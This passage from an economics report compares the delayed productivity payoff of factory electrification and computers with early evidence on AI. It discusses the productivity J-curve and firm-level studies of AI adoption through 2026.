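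Unit drive was also expensive. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. The machines also had to be redesigned. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War.

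### A forecast from the coal bill

An engineer in the mid-1890s could easily measure how much coal electricity saved. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was worth 0.1% to 0.75% of total costs. The whole cost of driving machinery, including engines and maintenance, was probably about 5% of production costs, so even eliminating it entirely would have saved only about that much.

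Many factories could not get even the small saving. The electrical engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for factories that needed little power, but that steam was cheaper for those that needed a lot, so it made sense for the owner of a large mill to keep the steam engine that year.

The coal calculation has the same form as the simplest AI forecast, which multiplies the time saved on a task by the task's share of all work. The coal calculation was accurate about coal but missed the effect on output. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. Many had raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they used several times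 as much power as the old system.

These manufacturers reported their own successes at technical meetings, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to speak up. A modern study described below estimates an average gain of about 10% in one industry, which is still more than ten times the most generous estimate based on the coal bill.

### What the adoption figures would have suggested in 1919

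Devine compiles figures for electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery and for output per hour in American manufacturing. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from his productivity index.

| Year | Electricity's share of factory drive | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Growth per year over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 2.4% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 1.4% |
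| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% |

Nobody had this table in 1919, because the economist John Kendrick did not publish the productivity series until 1961. A forecaster who had it would have seen productivity growth slow in every decade as electricity spread. She might reasonably have concluded that factory motors did little for productivity, or that most of their effect had already occurred, since a share of 53% could not double. Extending the trend of 1899 to 1919 would have given her an index of about 211 for 1929, and the actual figure was about 50% higher.

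Total factor productivity shows an even sharper break. David and Wright estimate that it grew 0.2% a year in manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few booming industries such as cars cannot explain it. Output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by about half in the 1920s.

The adoption figures were misleading partly because they counted every motor alike. One large motor turning the old line shaft added as much to electricity's share of factory power as small motors of the same total capacity driving a hundred machines separately, although the small motors were worth far more. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which arrangement factories used. Electricity's share rose by almost 50 percentage points in the twenty years before 1919 without any acceleration in productivity,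 and by 25 points in the 1920s, when productivity growth rose sharply. Surveys that count a firm as an AI user when one department has a licence have the same weakness.

The economic historian Paul David made this episode famous in 1990 with a short article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have complained that dynamos (electric generators) were everywhere except in the productivity figures, and that the gains did not come until about half of factory power was electric and firms were building new plants around it. He and Gavin Wright later gave two main reasons for the delay. Before the 1920s, scrapping an old factory that still worked was rarely profitable, and electricity from power companies was expensive until its price fell substantially after about 1914. Manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of factory motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919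 they bought the electricity for 57% of it.

### How much of the boom came from electricity

Other things besides electricity changed in the 1920s. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. War and then new laws in 1920 and 1924 ended this mass immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully, keeping workers longer and giving them more responsibility, which suited the new factories. Henry Ford's assembly methods, which he openly promoted to other manufacturers, also spread in these years.

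Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, reports that two earlier studies, one of them David's, credited electricity with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929. That is about 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points a year, a very large contribution for one technology. By these estimates, at least half of the growth came from something else. A forecaster in 1919 who knew exactly what motors would do, but did not foresee the coming immigration laws, would still have missed much of the boom.

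Other countries had different lags. In Britain, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Growth was faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, and Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2% in the 1930s. By 1930 Japan had moved to electric power more completely than the United States had, using foreign technology and often putting small motors into workshops that had never had steam engines.

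David and Wright conclude that countries that adopt a technology later can move faster because they avoid the pioneers' mistakes. Since the rise in Japan was much smoother, they also suspect that the First World War held back American investment and delayed some of its gains until the 1920s. The American delay was therefore partly the result of one country's history, and a forecaster should not treat its length as typical.

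### Mill by mill

David and Devine relied on national figures and engineers' accounts. Damron tested the story on individual factories, using reports that 714 North Carolina cotton mills filed with the state between 1905 and 1926. In 1905, 5% of the mills used electricity and 82% used steam. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% used steam.

Mills with electricity produced 13% more per worker than mills without it, but well-run mills may have been the first to adopt. Damron therefore compared the change at each mill after it adopted electricity with the change over the same period at mills that did not switch. By this measure, electricity raised output per worker by 10% and TFP by 9%. Because TFP rose almost as much as output per worker, additional machinery and power explain little of the gain. Damron also found no sign that electric mills made better cloth or ran more night shifts, two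 other benefits that historians had proposed. The reports do not describe floor plans, so he concludes by elimination that the mills must have rearranged their machines to move material through faster.

Damron also found that mills running entirely on electricity had a much larger lead over the rest than mills that combined it with steam or water. That fits David's account, in which old equipment limits the gains from new equipment. However, this comparison is between different mills, and better-managed companies may have been more likely to switch completely.

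The 10% gain is large for a mill but small compared with the 72% rise in output per hour across American manufacturing in the 1920s. Cotton mills may have gained less than other industries, and a factory built from scratch around electric motors probably gained more than an old one that switched to them. Even so, the gap is another reason to doubt that electricity caused most of the boom.

Damron also found that mills with water power were slower to switch to electricity than those with steam, apparently because they had already paid for their equipment. In other industries, factories owned by corporations adopted electricity more than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were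 not.

### Cheap power and fast gains

The role of distance suggests a simpler explanation for the delay, which is that electricity was not yet good value for most factories. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested this with census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940.

Before long-distance transmission became practical, electricity was cheap only near hydroelectric plants. Cheap power mattered more to industries that used a lot of it. The researchers therefore measured the productivity gap between electricity-intensive and other industries in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. They compared it with the same gap in counties further away. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the gap should have widened more near the plants.

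Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity quickly raised output per worker where it was available. By 1900, being near a power plant had raised output per worker by 4% in industries that used a lot of power, relative to those that needed little. By 1920 the difference was 11%, and it stayed there until 1940. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that benefited had also invested in more machinery per worker and changed their mix of jobs, so reorganisation did not take a generation. When the researchers ignored geography and compared only industries, as earlier studies had done, the gains did not appear until 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was that electricity was expensive or unavailable in most places.

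The owners of a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, had a river nearby but no practical way to connect water wheels to the machinery. In 1893 they accepted General Electric's proposal for group drive, although it was the most expensive bid. General Electric designed motors for the mill that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any it had built before, and the mill began using them in 1894. The need to develop new motors delayed the project by only about a year because the owners had a strong reason to pay for them.

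The early timing of the gains is the study's least certain finding. A 4% effect is large for 1900, when electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power nationally, though the share was presumably higher near the plants. When the researchers included only counties that already had a hydroelectric plant in 1900, the results were much noisier, with gains visible by 1920. The method also cannot detect benefits that all industries shared, such as those of the 1920s boom. The study is good evidence that cheap electricity produced gains within ten or twenty years, and it is consistent with the view that the largest national gains needed new factories.

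A forecaster in 1900 could have used this pattern by looking at factories near waterfalls. They already had the cheap power that others would get twenty years later, so their results were a better guide to the future than the national average, which mostly reflected places where electricity was expensive.

### Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The investment firm HB Wealth (2026) calls this a throwaway line in a discussion of manufacturing competitiveness, but economists have debated it ever since as the Solow paradox.

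IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984. The economist Alan Krueger later used government surveys to show that the share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from about 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. Based on a matching question in the Harvard tracker, generative AI use passed that 1989 level less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with eight years for computers after IBM's first personal computer.

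Meanwhile, productivity growth was low. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 and by 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997. A forecaster extrapolating from productivity data in 1987 would have expected slow growth to continue, and would have been right for eight years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity in private business grew by about 1.5% a year in 1990–95 and about 2.5% a year in 1995–98.

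A forecaster who preferred worker-level data would have made the opposite mistake. Krueger found that workers who used computers earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who did not. If the whole difference came from computers, which 37% of workers used, they had already made the workforce about 4% to 6% more productive by 1989. But in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found wage differences almost as large in West Germany for workers who used pencils, or who sat down at work. Using a pencil is unlikely to raise wages that much. Well-paid office workers use pencils and were also the first to get computers, so selection probably accounts for much of the gap Krueger found.

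### Too few computers to matter

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in a 1994 Brookings paper that there was little to explain, because businesses still owned too few computers to affect the national figures. Their reasoning uses growth accounting, a method for dividing growth among its sources:

contribution to growth = share of national income that computers earn × growth rate of the stock of computers

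If income from computers is about 1% of national income and the stock of computers grows by about 20% a year, computers add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth (0.01 × 20%). Labour productivity growth had fallen by 2.2 points, so computers could have worked as well as their buyers hoped and still barely shown up in the productivity figures. The slowdown had also begun in the early 1970s, well before the personal computer, so computers cannot have been its original cause.

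This explanation held up well. In 2000 the same two economists credited the use and production of information technology with about two thirds of the acceleration in productivity in the late 1990s, when firms owned far more of it. Early AI may be in the position computers were in before then. If AI saved about 2% of work hours over four years, it would add roughly half a point a year to growth even if all the saved time became output, which is less than the ordinary swings in productivity.

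Computers were also expensive and limited in the 1980s. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports research by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs, attributes the delay partly to high prices for semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. Those prices fell only in the 1990s, after regulators intervened and competition increased. Many uses of computers, above all the internet, also needed many users before they were worth much to anyone. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found both a long delay and rapid price falls after each of three breakthroughs: steam power, electricity and information technology. If a technology becomes much cheaper over several decades, it is poor value for most buyers in its early years.

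### Right about the present

Suppose an insurance company bought computers in 1985 and gained nothing from them. Perhaps the computers could have saved it a lot of money, but its clerks still passed paper files from desk to desk, so the company's results understated what the technology could already do. Or perhaps the computers were too slow and expensive for insurance work, and the results were accurate. The company would probably gain in the end either way, so a forecaster cannot tell from its disappointing results which explanation is right.

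The two cases lead to different forecasts. If poor organisation was the problem, gains will grow with the time since each firm started, and firms that wait will fall behind. But gains will depend on the technology's price and quality if poor technology was the problem, and a firm that waits ten years will lose little. In that case, a forecaster should track the capability and price of the best available version, and use the number of years only as a rough substitute.

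Fiszbein and colleagues' results suggest that the main problem with electricity before 1920 was poor value. Factories with cheap power gained quickly, and the others were right not to expect much yet. Early data on factories without cheap power were accurate at the time but a poor guide to the 1920s. For computers, a study of large firms supports the organisational explanation.

### Returns that grew with time

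Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied whether firms that increased their computer use more also raised output and productivity more. Their data covered 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, and they measured changes over periods of one to seven years.

Over one year, computers raised output by about as much as they cost to own and run. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. A firm's accounts a year after a purchase would therefore not have shown most of the eventual benefit. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the extra return came from slow and costly changes that firms made alongside the computers, such as new ways of organising work. Standard productivity calculations leave out much of the spending on these changes, so part of the large long-run return is a return on that uncounted spending.

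Errors in the data could produce a similar pattern. Slight errors in a firm's yearly computer figures can be large relative to a one-year change but matter much less for a seven-year change, so the short-run effect looks too small. Such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If firms' true growth in computers varied independently from year to year, the errors in measured one-year growth would need 14 times the variance of true one-year growth to make a constant effect look five times larger over seven years than over one. Somewhat smaller errors would be enough if the same firms kept growing fastest.

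*Beyond the productivity paradox*, an earlier article by the same economists, offers more direct evidence on organisation. According to AcaWiki's summary, it found that firms with both computers and decentralised work practices were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none. Well-managed firms may have been more likely to adopt both, so some of the 5% may reflect good management. Still, the pattern resembles that of the cotton mills, where those that switched completely were furthest ahead.

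Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue in *Beyond Computation* that the link between computers and productivity appeared in firms' data well before it appeared in national statistics. Some benefits may never have appeared in national statistics. For example, a bank customer who can withdraw cash at midnight is better off, but official statistics may record little or no extra output. Such mismeasurement surely happened, but it cannot easily explain the productivity slowdown after 1973. Official statistics missed quality improvements before then too, so to account for the slowdown, they would have had to understate annual productivity growth by about two percentage points more than before.

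### Goldman's dates

Peng's research, as Lichtenberg reports it in Fortune, compares industries to measure how long computers took to raise productivity, counting from 1981, when the personal computer went on sale. Investment in information technology slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years and had little effect in the next four. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12 (1993). The boom in national productivity came about 15 years after the personal computer went on sale.

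Peng also estimates that every dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment in software, data systems and reorganisation, so hardware was at most 37% of the full cost (1 / 2.70). The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to 1981, the same timetable puts the first clear gains from AI in about 2030 and the peak in 2034. These dates depend heavily on the starting year. Companies had used computers for payroll and accounts since the 1950s, and counting from then would make the delay more than 30 years. Peng's timetable may also partly reflect falling equipment prices. Most industries began investing heavily in the early 1980s, so they all reached the eighth year after adoption at about the same time, just before the price falls of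 the 1990s. If cheaper equipment caused much of the gain, the timetable for AI depends on how fast AI improves, and AI models have improved much faster since 2022 than personal computers did in their first four years.

Lichtenberg also reports that companies are reorganising work more slowly for AI than they did for computers in the 1990s, and suggests that AI's benefits may take even longer to appear. But by Peng's own account, spending on reorganisation took off only in the mid-1990s, more than ten years after the first personal computers. If AI followed the same timetable, we would expect this spending to be low now, in AI's fourth year.

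## What is the productivity J-curve, and do firms using AI follow it?

When a firm trains its staff or redesigns a process, its accounts show the wages but usually not the asset they paid for. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this distorts official productivity figures. While firms are building these hidden assets, measured total factor productivity (TFP) is too low, because the statistics count the workers' labor but not the assets they are building. Later, when the assets help produce goods and services, measured TFP is too high, because the statistics count the extra output but not the assets. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, a little like the letter J.

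Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the J-curve in this original sense as "really an error in measuring total factor productivity". Other economists also use the term for a real loss of output while firms adjust to a technology. Forecasters often use the J-curve to explain why AI has had little visible effect so far, but the two meanings support different forecasts.

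### A firm that builds something nobody counts

An earlier draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes a company that wants customers to order online instead of in person. Its staff produce less for sale while they write the ordering system and teach customers to use it. The company ends up with software skills, new hiring practices and customers with new habits, none of which appear on its balance sheet.

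In this invented example, a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI in year 2, 20 in year 3 and 10 in year 4. For each year a worker spends on redesign, the firm makes one fewer unit of goods but gains an asset that then yields 0.2 units a year. For simplicity, the asset never wears out.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced | Measured TFP | True TFP | Measured TFP if the redesign is worthless |
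|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 20 | 82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 10 | 96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each year, statisticians count 100 workers and divide the goods produced by that number. In year 3, 80 workers make 80 units and the asset created by year 2's redesign work adds two more, so measured TFP is 0.82. A full count would add the 20 units of new assets to output, for a total of 102. It would also add the two units of service from the existing asset to inputs, bringing them to 102, so true TFP is 1.00. In year 5, a full count gives 108 for both output and inputs, so true TFP is again 1.00.

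True TFP never changes in this example. The firm gave up 40 units of goods and now gets eight more a year, a return of 20%. Its output per worker has risen by 8%, but that rise came from the investment. The J-curve alone therefore gives no reason to expect a boom larger than the return on the hidden investment. A larger boom would require the technology to also make the firm better at turning inputs into output.

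### The growth-accounting equation

The standard way to measure TFP growth starts from

g_Y = s_K × g_K + s_N × g_N + g_A

where g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_K of capital and g_N of labour. s_K and s_N are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Whatever growth is left over, g_A, is TFP growth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add investment to this. Let I be the quantity of measured investment, such as computers, and z its price. Let λ be what each unit is worth to the firm once it is installed, including the training and reorganisation that go with it. If λ/z is 10, each dollar spent on computers comes with nine dollars of assets that nobody counts. As a share of measured output, the hidden investment is

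u = (λ/z − 1) × (z × I / Y)

Leaving it out causes two errors. Output growth is too low by u × g_I, where g_I is the growth rate of investment. Input growth is also too low, because the hidden assets already in place are helping to produce. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of someone's income, and the statistics record wages correctly, so the missing output must be missing income of capital. Capital's true share is therefore higher by the same u, and the missing contribution of inputs is u × g_K. Subtracting one error from the other gives

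true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (z × I / Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Suppose firms spend 1% of output on a technology, λ/z is 5, investment grows 30% a year and the capital stock grows 5%. Measured TFP growth is then too low by 4 × 0.01 × 0.25, or one percentage point a year. If investment growth slows to 5%, the error disappears, although firms are still putting 4% of output into hidden assets. If investment stops growing, measured TFP growth is too high by 0.2 points.

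Weak productivity *growth* can therefore reflect hidden investment only while that investment grows faster than the capital stock. A large but steady flow of spending on training and reorganisation does not depress measured growth. To judge whether hidden investment explains weak growth, forecasters need to know how fast firms' AI spending is rising, not how large it is.

### How large the error was for software

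Nobody can observe λ directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, they attribute the difference to hidden assets and adjustment costs. In the 2018 draft, each dollar of recorded assets at listed American firms was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated R&D with $1.90 to $3.00. They had no comparable data on firms' software, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar of software. An earlier study had found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of about $4.

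Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once hidden assets tied to hardware and software are included. Most of the gap comes from software. In the draft, R&D made almost no difference, despite firms' heavy investment in it, because R&D spending had grown steadily for decades. Investment in computer hardware had slowed, which made measured TFP growth about 0.2 points too high in 2016. Software investment was still accelerating, which made measured growth about 0.9 points too low.

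These corrections do not explain the long slowdown in American productivity. Measured annual TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points lower in 2005–17 than in 1995–2004. The drop is larger in the draft's corrected series, at 1.68 points, because hidden investment was also large in the 1990s.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on share prices. A company's market value can exceed its recorded assets because the company has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and either would make its hidden assets look larger than they are. This is a serious problem for AI in 2026, because high share prices partly reflect a belief in AI's future value, which is what a forecaster wants to test.

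The draft also includes an early calculation of how much hidden AI investment would explain the slowdown in American growth. GDP grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, leaving a shortfall of about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016. For AI to explain the whole 2017 shortfall, each recorded dollar would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was not implausible for 2017, but that AI investment had been too small to matter much in earlier years.

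By their own equation, the calculation overstates how much hidden investment lowered measured growth. Hidden investment of $107 billion is 0.55% of GDP, but it lowers measured growth by 0.55 percentage points only if hidden investment was close to zero the year before. If AI investment was growing 50 percentage points faster than the capital stock, measured growth would have been about 0.28 points too low.

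### Five countries, one large dip

In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. They found that software alone made measured US TFP growth too low by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. When they added R&D and organisational capital (a firm's accumulated ways of working), the error reached 1.6 points in 2019.

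The errors elsewhere were much smaller. Japan's curve was nearly flat, and in Germany the error from software mostly stayed below 0.4 points. Britain came closest to a complete J. Spending on organisational capital made its measured TFP growth up to 0.8 points too low, then too high after 2018.

Bounfour and colleagues suggest that firms in Europe and Japan bought software that American companies had paid to develop, and avoided costly reorganisation. If they are right, a country or firm can adopt a technology without a dip in productivity because it is investing little, and it should not expect productivity to rise much later. Forecasters should not take the absence of a dip as a sign of easy adoption.

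The size of the American figure is uncertain. The peak error from software since 2006 is twice the 0.7 points that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The data didn't include listed firms' software, so Bounfour and colleagues estimated it from the industry's average ratio of software to total assets. They used the five-country average of λ where a country's own estimate was implausibly low. American software companies also sell worldwide, and some of their market value may come from dominating the world market. The finding that the United States differs from the other countries is more convincing than the 1.6-point estimate. The data end in 2020, so the study tests the model on the software era, not on generative AI.

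### When output really falls

Suppose a factory lets an AI system adjust its machines, and for six months the factory makes more faulty parts than it did with the old settings. It produces fewer usable parts from the same labour and materials, so the fall in measured TFP is correct. An economist could still call the loss an investment, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do with adjustment costs, but only if the staff learn something lasting from the faulty parts.

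In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of dip in US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. One dataset covers plants in 2021, averaging about 170 employees each. The other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracks their growth to 2021. The AI they studied predates ChatGPT and includes machine vision, sales forecasting and software that predicts when equipment will fail. About 23% of plants used some form of it in 2021.

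The researchers combined the answers on AI use into one index. In 2021, plants one standard deviation higher on the index had about 1.3% lower TFP, after accounting for size, industry, management practices, education and other digital technology. When a firm increased its AI use by one standard deviation between 2012 and 2017, its TFP fell by about 2%.

A third estimate is far larger. Plants that choose AI may differ from others in ways the data miss, so McElheran and colleagues looked for something that affects AI use but has no other connection with productivity. They used plant managers' answers about what stood in the way of AI. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise used about 8% more AI. Based on this difference, they estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in AI use lowered TFP by 44%.

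The 44% is the effect for plants that used AI heavily only because expertise was not an obstacle, about 3% of the sample, rather than an average for all plants. It does not reflect plants that would have adopted AI anyway, presumably because they expected the most from it, or plants that would never have adopted it. The plants in the 3% were 42% more likely than the average plant to belong to a company with several sites, but 60% less likely to have highly digitised information, so they had started using AI without much of the data it needs.

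The method also extrapolates from a small difference. If "8% more AI" means 0.08 standard deviations, the plants without an expertise problem were only about 5% less productive than the others. Scaling up to a full standard deviation multiplies that gap, and any error in it, by about twelve. If two of the five percentage points had some other cause, the estimate would fall from 44% to about 29%. McElheran and colleagues found no link between expertise and productivity in two groups of plants where expertise had no bearing on AI use, which supports the method but cannot rule out a small bias. The evidence that AI lowered productivity at first is good, because three methods agree on the direction. A forecaster who needs a typical size for the drop should use 1% to 2%.

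### Where the losses came from

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to real disruption as well as mismeasurement. Alongside the large estimated losses, AI use raised stocks of half-finished goods, which factories hold as a buffer when production becomes less predictable. Plants also bought more industrial robots and cut their workforces.

Older plants had the largest productivity losses. At plants at least 25 years old, AI use led managers to drop established practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff and ensuring workers knew the production targets. This explains about half of the loss at those plants. These practices were also hidden assets, built up over decades, and the plants lost them while investing in AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' numerical estimates only add assets that go with new investment, so a firm that loses old ones is worse off than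 their J-curve implies.

Young firms may not have a dip. In estimates that let the effect of AI vary with a firm's age, the effect was positive for a brand-new firm. Firms that were trying to grow by entering new markets also lost less. In companies with several plants, the plants without AI seemed to benefit from its use at the company's other plants. A plant that loses output may therefore be running an experiment that helps the rest of the company, in which case plant-level figures would overstate the company's loss.

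### The recovery

Manufacturers that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over the next four years than other manufacturers. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity.

A loss before 2017 and faster growth afterward fit a J-curve, but the recovery is less certain than the loss. The growth figures cover only firms that still existed in 2021, so survivorship could account for part of the growth. The years after 2017 also include the pandemic, when firms with good digital systems may have coped better for reasons unrelated to AI. And since the surveys did not record when each firm started using AI, McElheran and colleagues cannot tell how long the dip lasts or when the gains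 exceed the losses. Older firms benefited less, so some firms that had losses may not recover.

### Firms that hire AI specialists

A study of more recent years finds gains without a visible dip. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a firm's AI investment by the share of its jobs that need AI skills. From 2018 to 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more growth in TFP, or roughly one extra point a year for each (reported in Long, 2026, *Fact of the Week*). Earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and offshoring do not explain the difference.

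Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge that a firm builds from experience of its own work. They classified jobs by their descriptions and found that 58% of AI jobs build this kind of knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024. The gains came from the AI jobs that build this knowledge. Babina, in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, adds that the gains were especially strong at firms that started with less organisation capital.

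This last result fits the Census findings well. When AI disrupts established routines, firms with few of them have less to lose than old factories do. But the result could simply mean that firms that started behind had more room to catch up.

The study provides direct evidence of the hidden asset, which the J-curve argument usually lacks. If AI workers are building uncounted assets that later raise output, part of the 7.5 points comes from the right-hand side of the J, where measured TFP rises because the statistics leave out those assets as an input. That part is a return on the firms' earlier spending, not a free gain in efficiency.

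A comparison over six years would miss a dip that lasted one or two. Firms may also hire more AI specialists because they expect to do well, and checking earlier trends would not reveal a change in prospects that managers saw coming. Most firms that use generative AI have hired no specialists and just pay for subscriptions. The results are therefore a better guide to what serious investment in AI can achieve than to what the average user will gain.

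### What ordinary firms are investing

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives thought that AI had raised their firm's labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected 3.0% in 2026. The survey also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment. Those answers imply much smaller gains for 2025, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in most other industries.

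Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the gap of one point or more reflects revenue that has not yet arrived and quality improvements that customers are not yet paying for. This sounds like the early part of a J-curve. The survey's figures on AI spending allow a rough check. The median firm had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of revenue. If each of those dollars came with nine dollars of hidden investment, as the 2018 draft assumed for software, the hidden investment would equal about 0.7% of revenue. With the $1.70 that Goldman Sachs estimated for computer hardware, it would equal about 0.13%.

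At a typical firm, hidden investment could explain between a tenth and two thirds of the gap, even if the firm had made no such investment the year before. The simplest explanation for the rest is that executives overestimate what AI does for them. Large firms spend more. The average planned budget was $8.3 million, or about 0.24% of the average revenue of $3.5 billion, so large firms' hidden investment could exceed 2% of revenue on the higher assumption. The calculation leaves out the unbudgeted time that employees spend learning AI, which may be the largest hidden investment.

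Much of the spending goes on subscriptions, particularly at small firms. In a later account of the survey, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues write that AI adoption "mostly involves renting intangible capital". A firm that rents still has to reorganise its work, but it does not have to build or train its own models. Its productivity dip should therefore be shallower than that of a manufacturer that installed machine vision on a production line in 2017. It can also stop paying if the tool does not help. Its later rise should be smaller too, because the AI developer owns much of the asset and can charge for it.

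### The dispute over American productivity

If AI has raised output across the economy, official figures for output per hour should eventually show it. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson pointed to American productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025 and argued that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubted that AI was visible in the national data at all. Imas thought the economy might still be on the descending part of the J-curve.

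Revised Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from March 2026, which Bounfour and colleagues cite, show that productivity has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. If it grew 2.7% in 2025, it grew about 2.0% a year over the five years before. Growth had already risen by about half a point before 2025, in a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT's release. That leaves about 0.7 points of 2025's growth that factors specific to that year could explain.

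AI could have supplied a good part of those 0.7 points. In the Harvard tracker, time savings rose from 1.41% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.16% in early 2026. By the conversion that Bick and colleagues used, this would add almost 0.5% a year to output if workers used every saved hour to produce more. If they used only a third of the saved hours that way, AI would account for about a fifth of the extra growth. A single year is weak evidence, since annual productivity growth often moves by a point or more without any change in technology. Spending on data centres adds to GDP whether or not AI's users become more productive, so a forecaster should subtract it before crediting them with faster growth.

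Even if AI did raise productivity in 2025, calling that gain a "harvest" does not fit the J-curve model. In the model, measured productivity growth is too high only when hidden investment grows more slowly than the capital stock. AI investment was rising steeply in 2025 and 2026, and Baslandze and colleagues found that many small firms planned to start investing only in 2026. At that stage, the equation implies that official figures still understate productivity growth, so any gain from AI in the 2025 figures would have appeared despite the J-curve error.

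A delayed payoff from older software is more plausible. Bounfour and colleagues estimate that measured American TFP growth was 1.6 percentage points too low in 2019. If that error has since shrunk by half a point, measured growth would have risen by the same amount, about the size of the acceleration before 2025, with no change in true growth. They attribute the faster growth to digitalisation in services. Older software fits the timing better than generative AI does, but their data stop before the years in question.

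The next year of data will help settle the dispute. Time savings in the tracker have been flat since early 2026. If productivity growth stays near 2.7% while they remain flat, the hours workers save with AI cannot be the main cause, unless the survey is missing work that AI agents do unattended. If growth falls back towards 2%, 2025 was probably an ordinary good year, or AI gave productivity a one-time boost.

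### If reorganisation is running late

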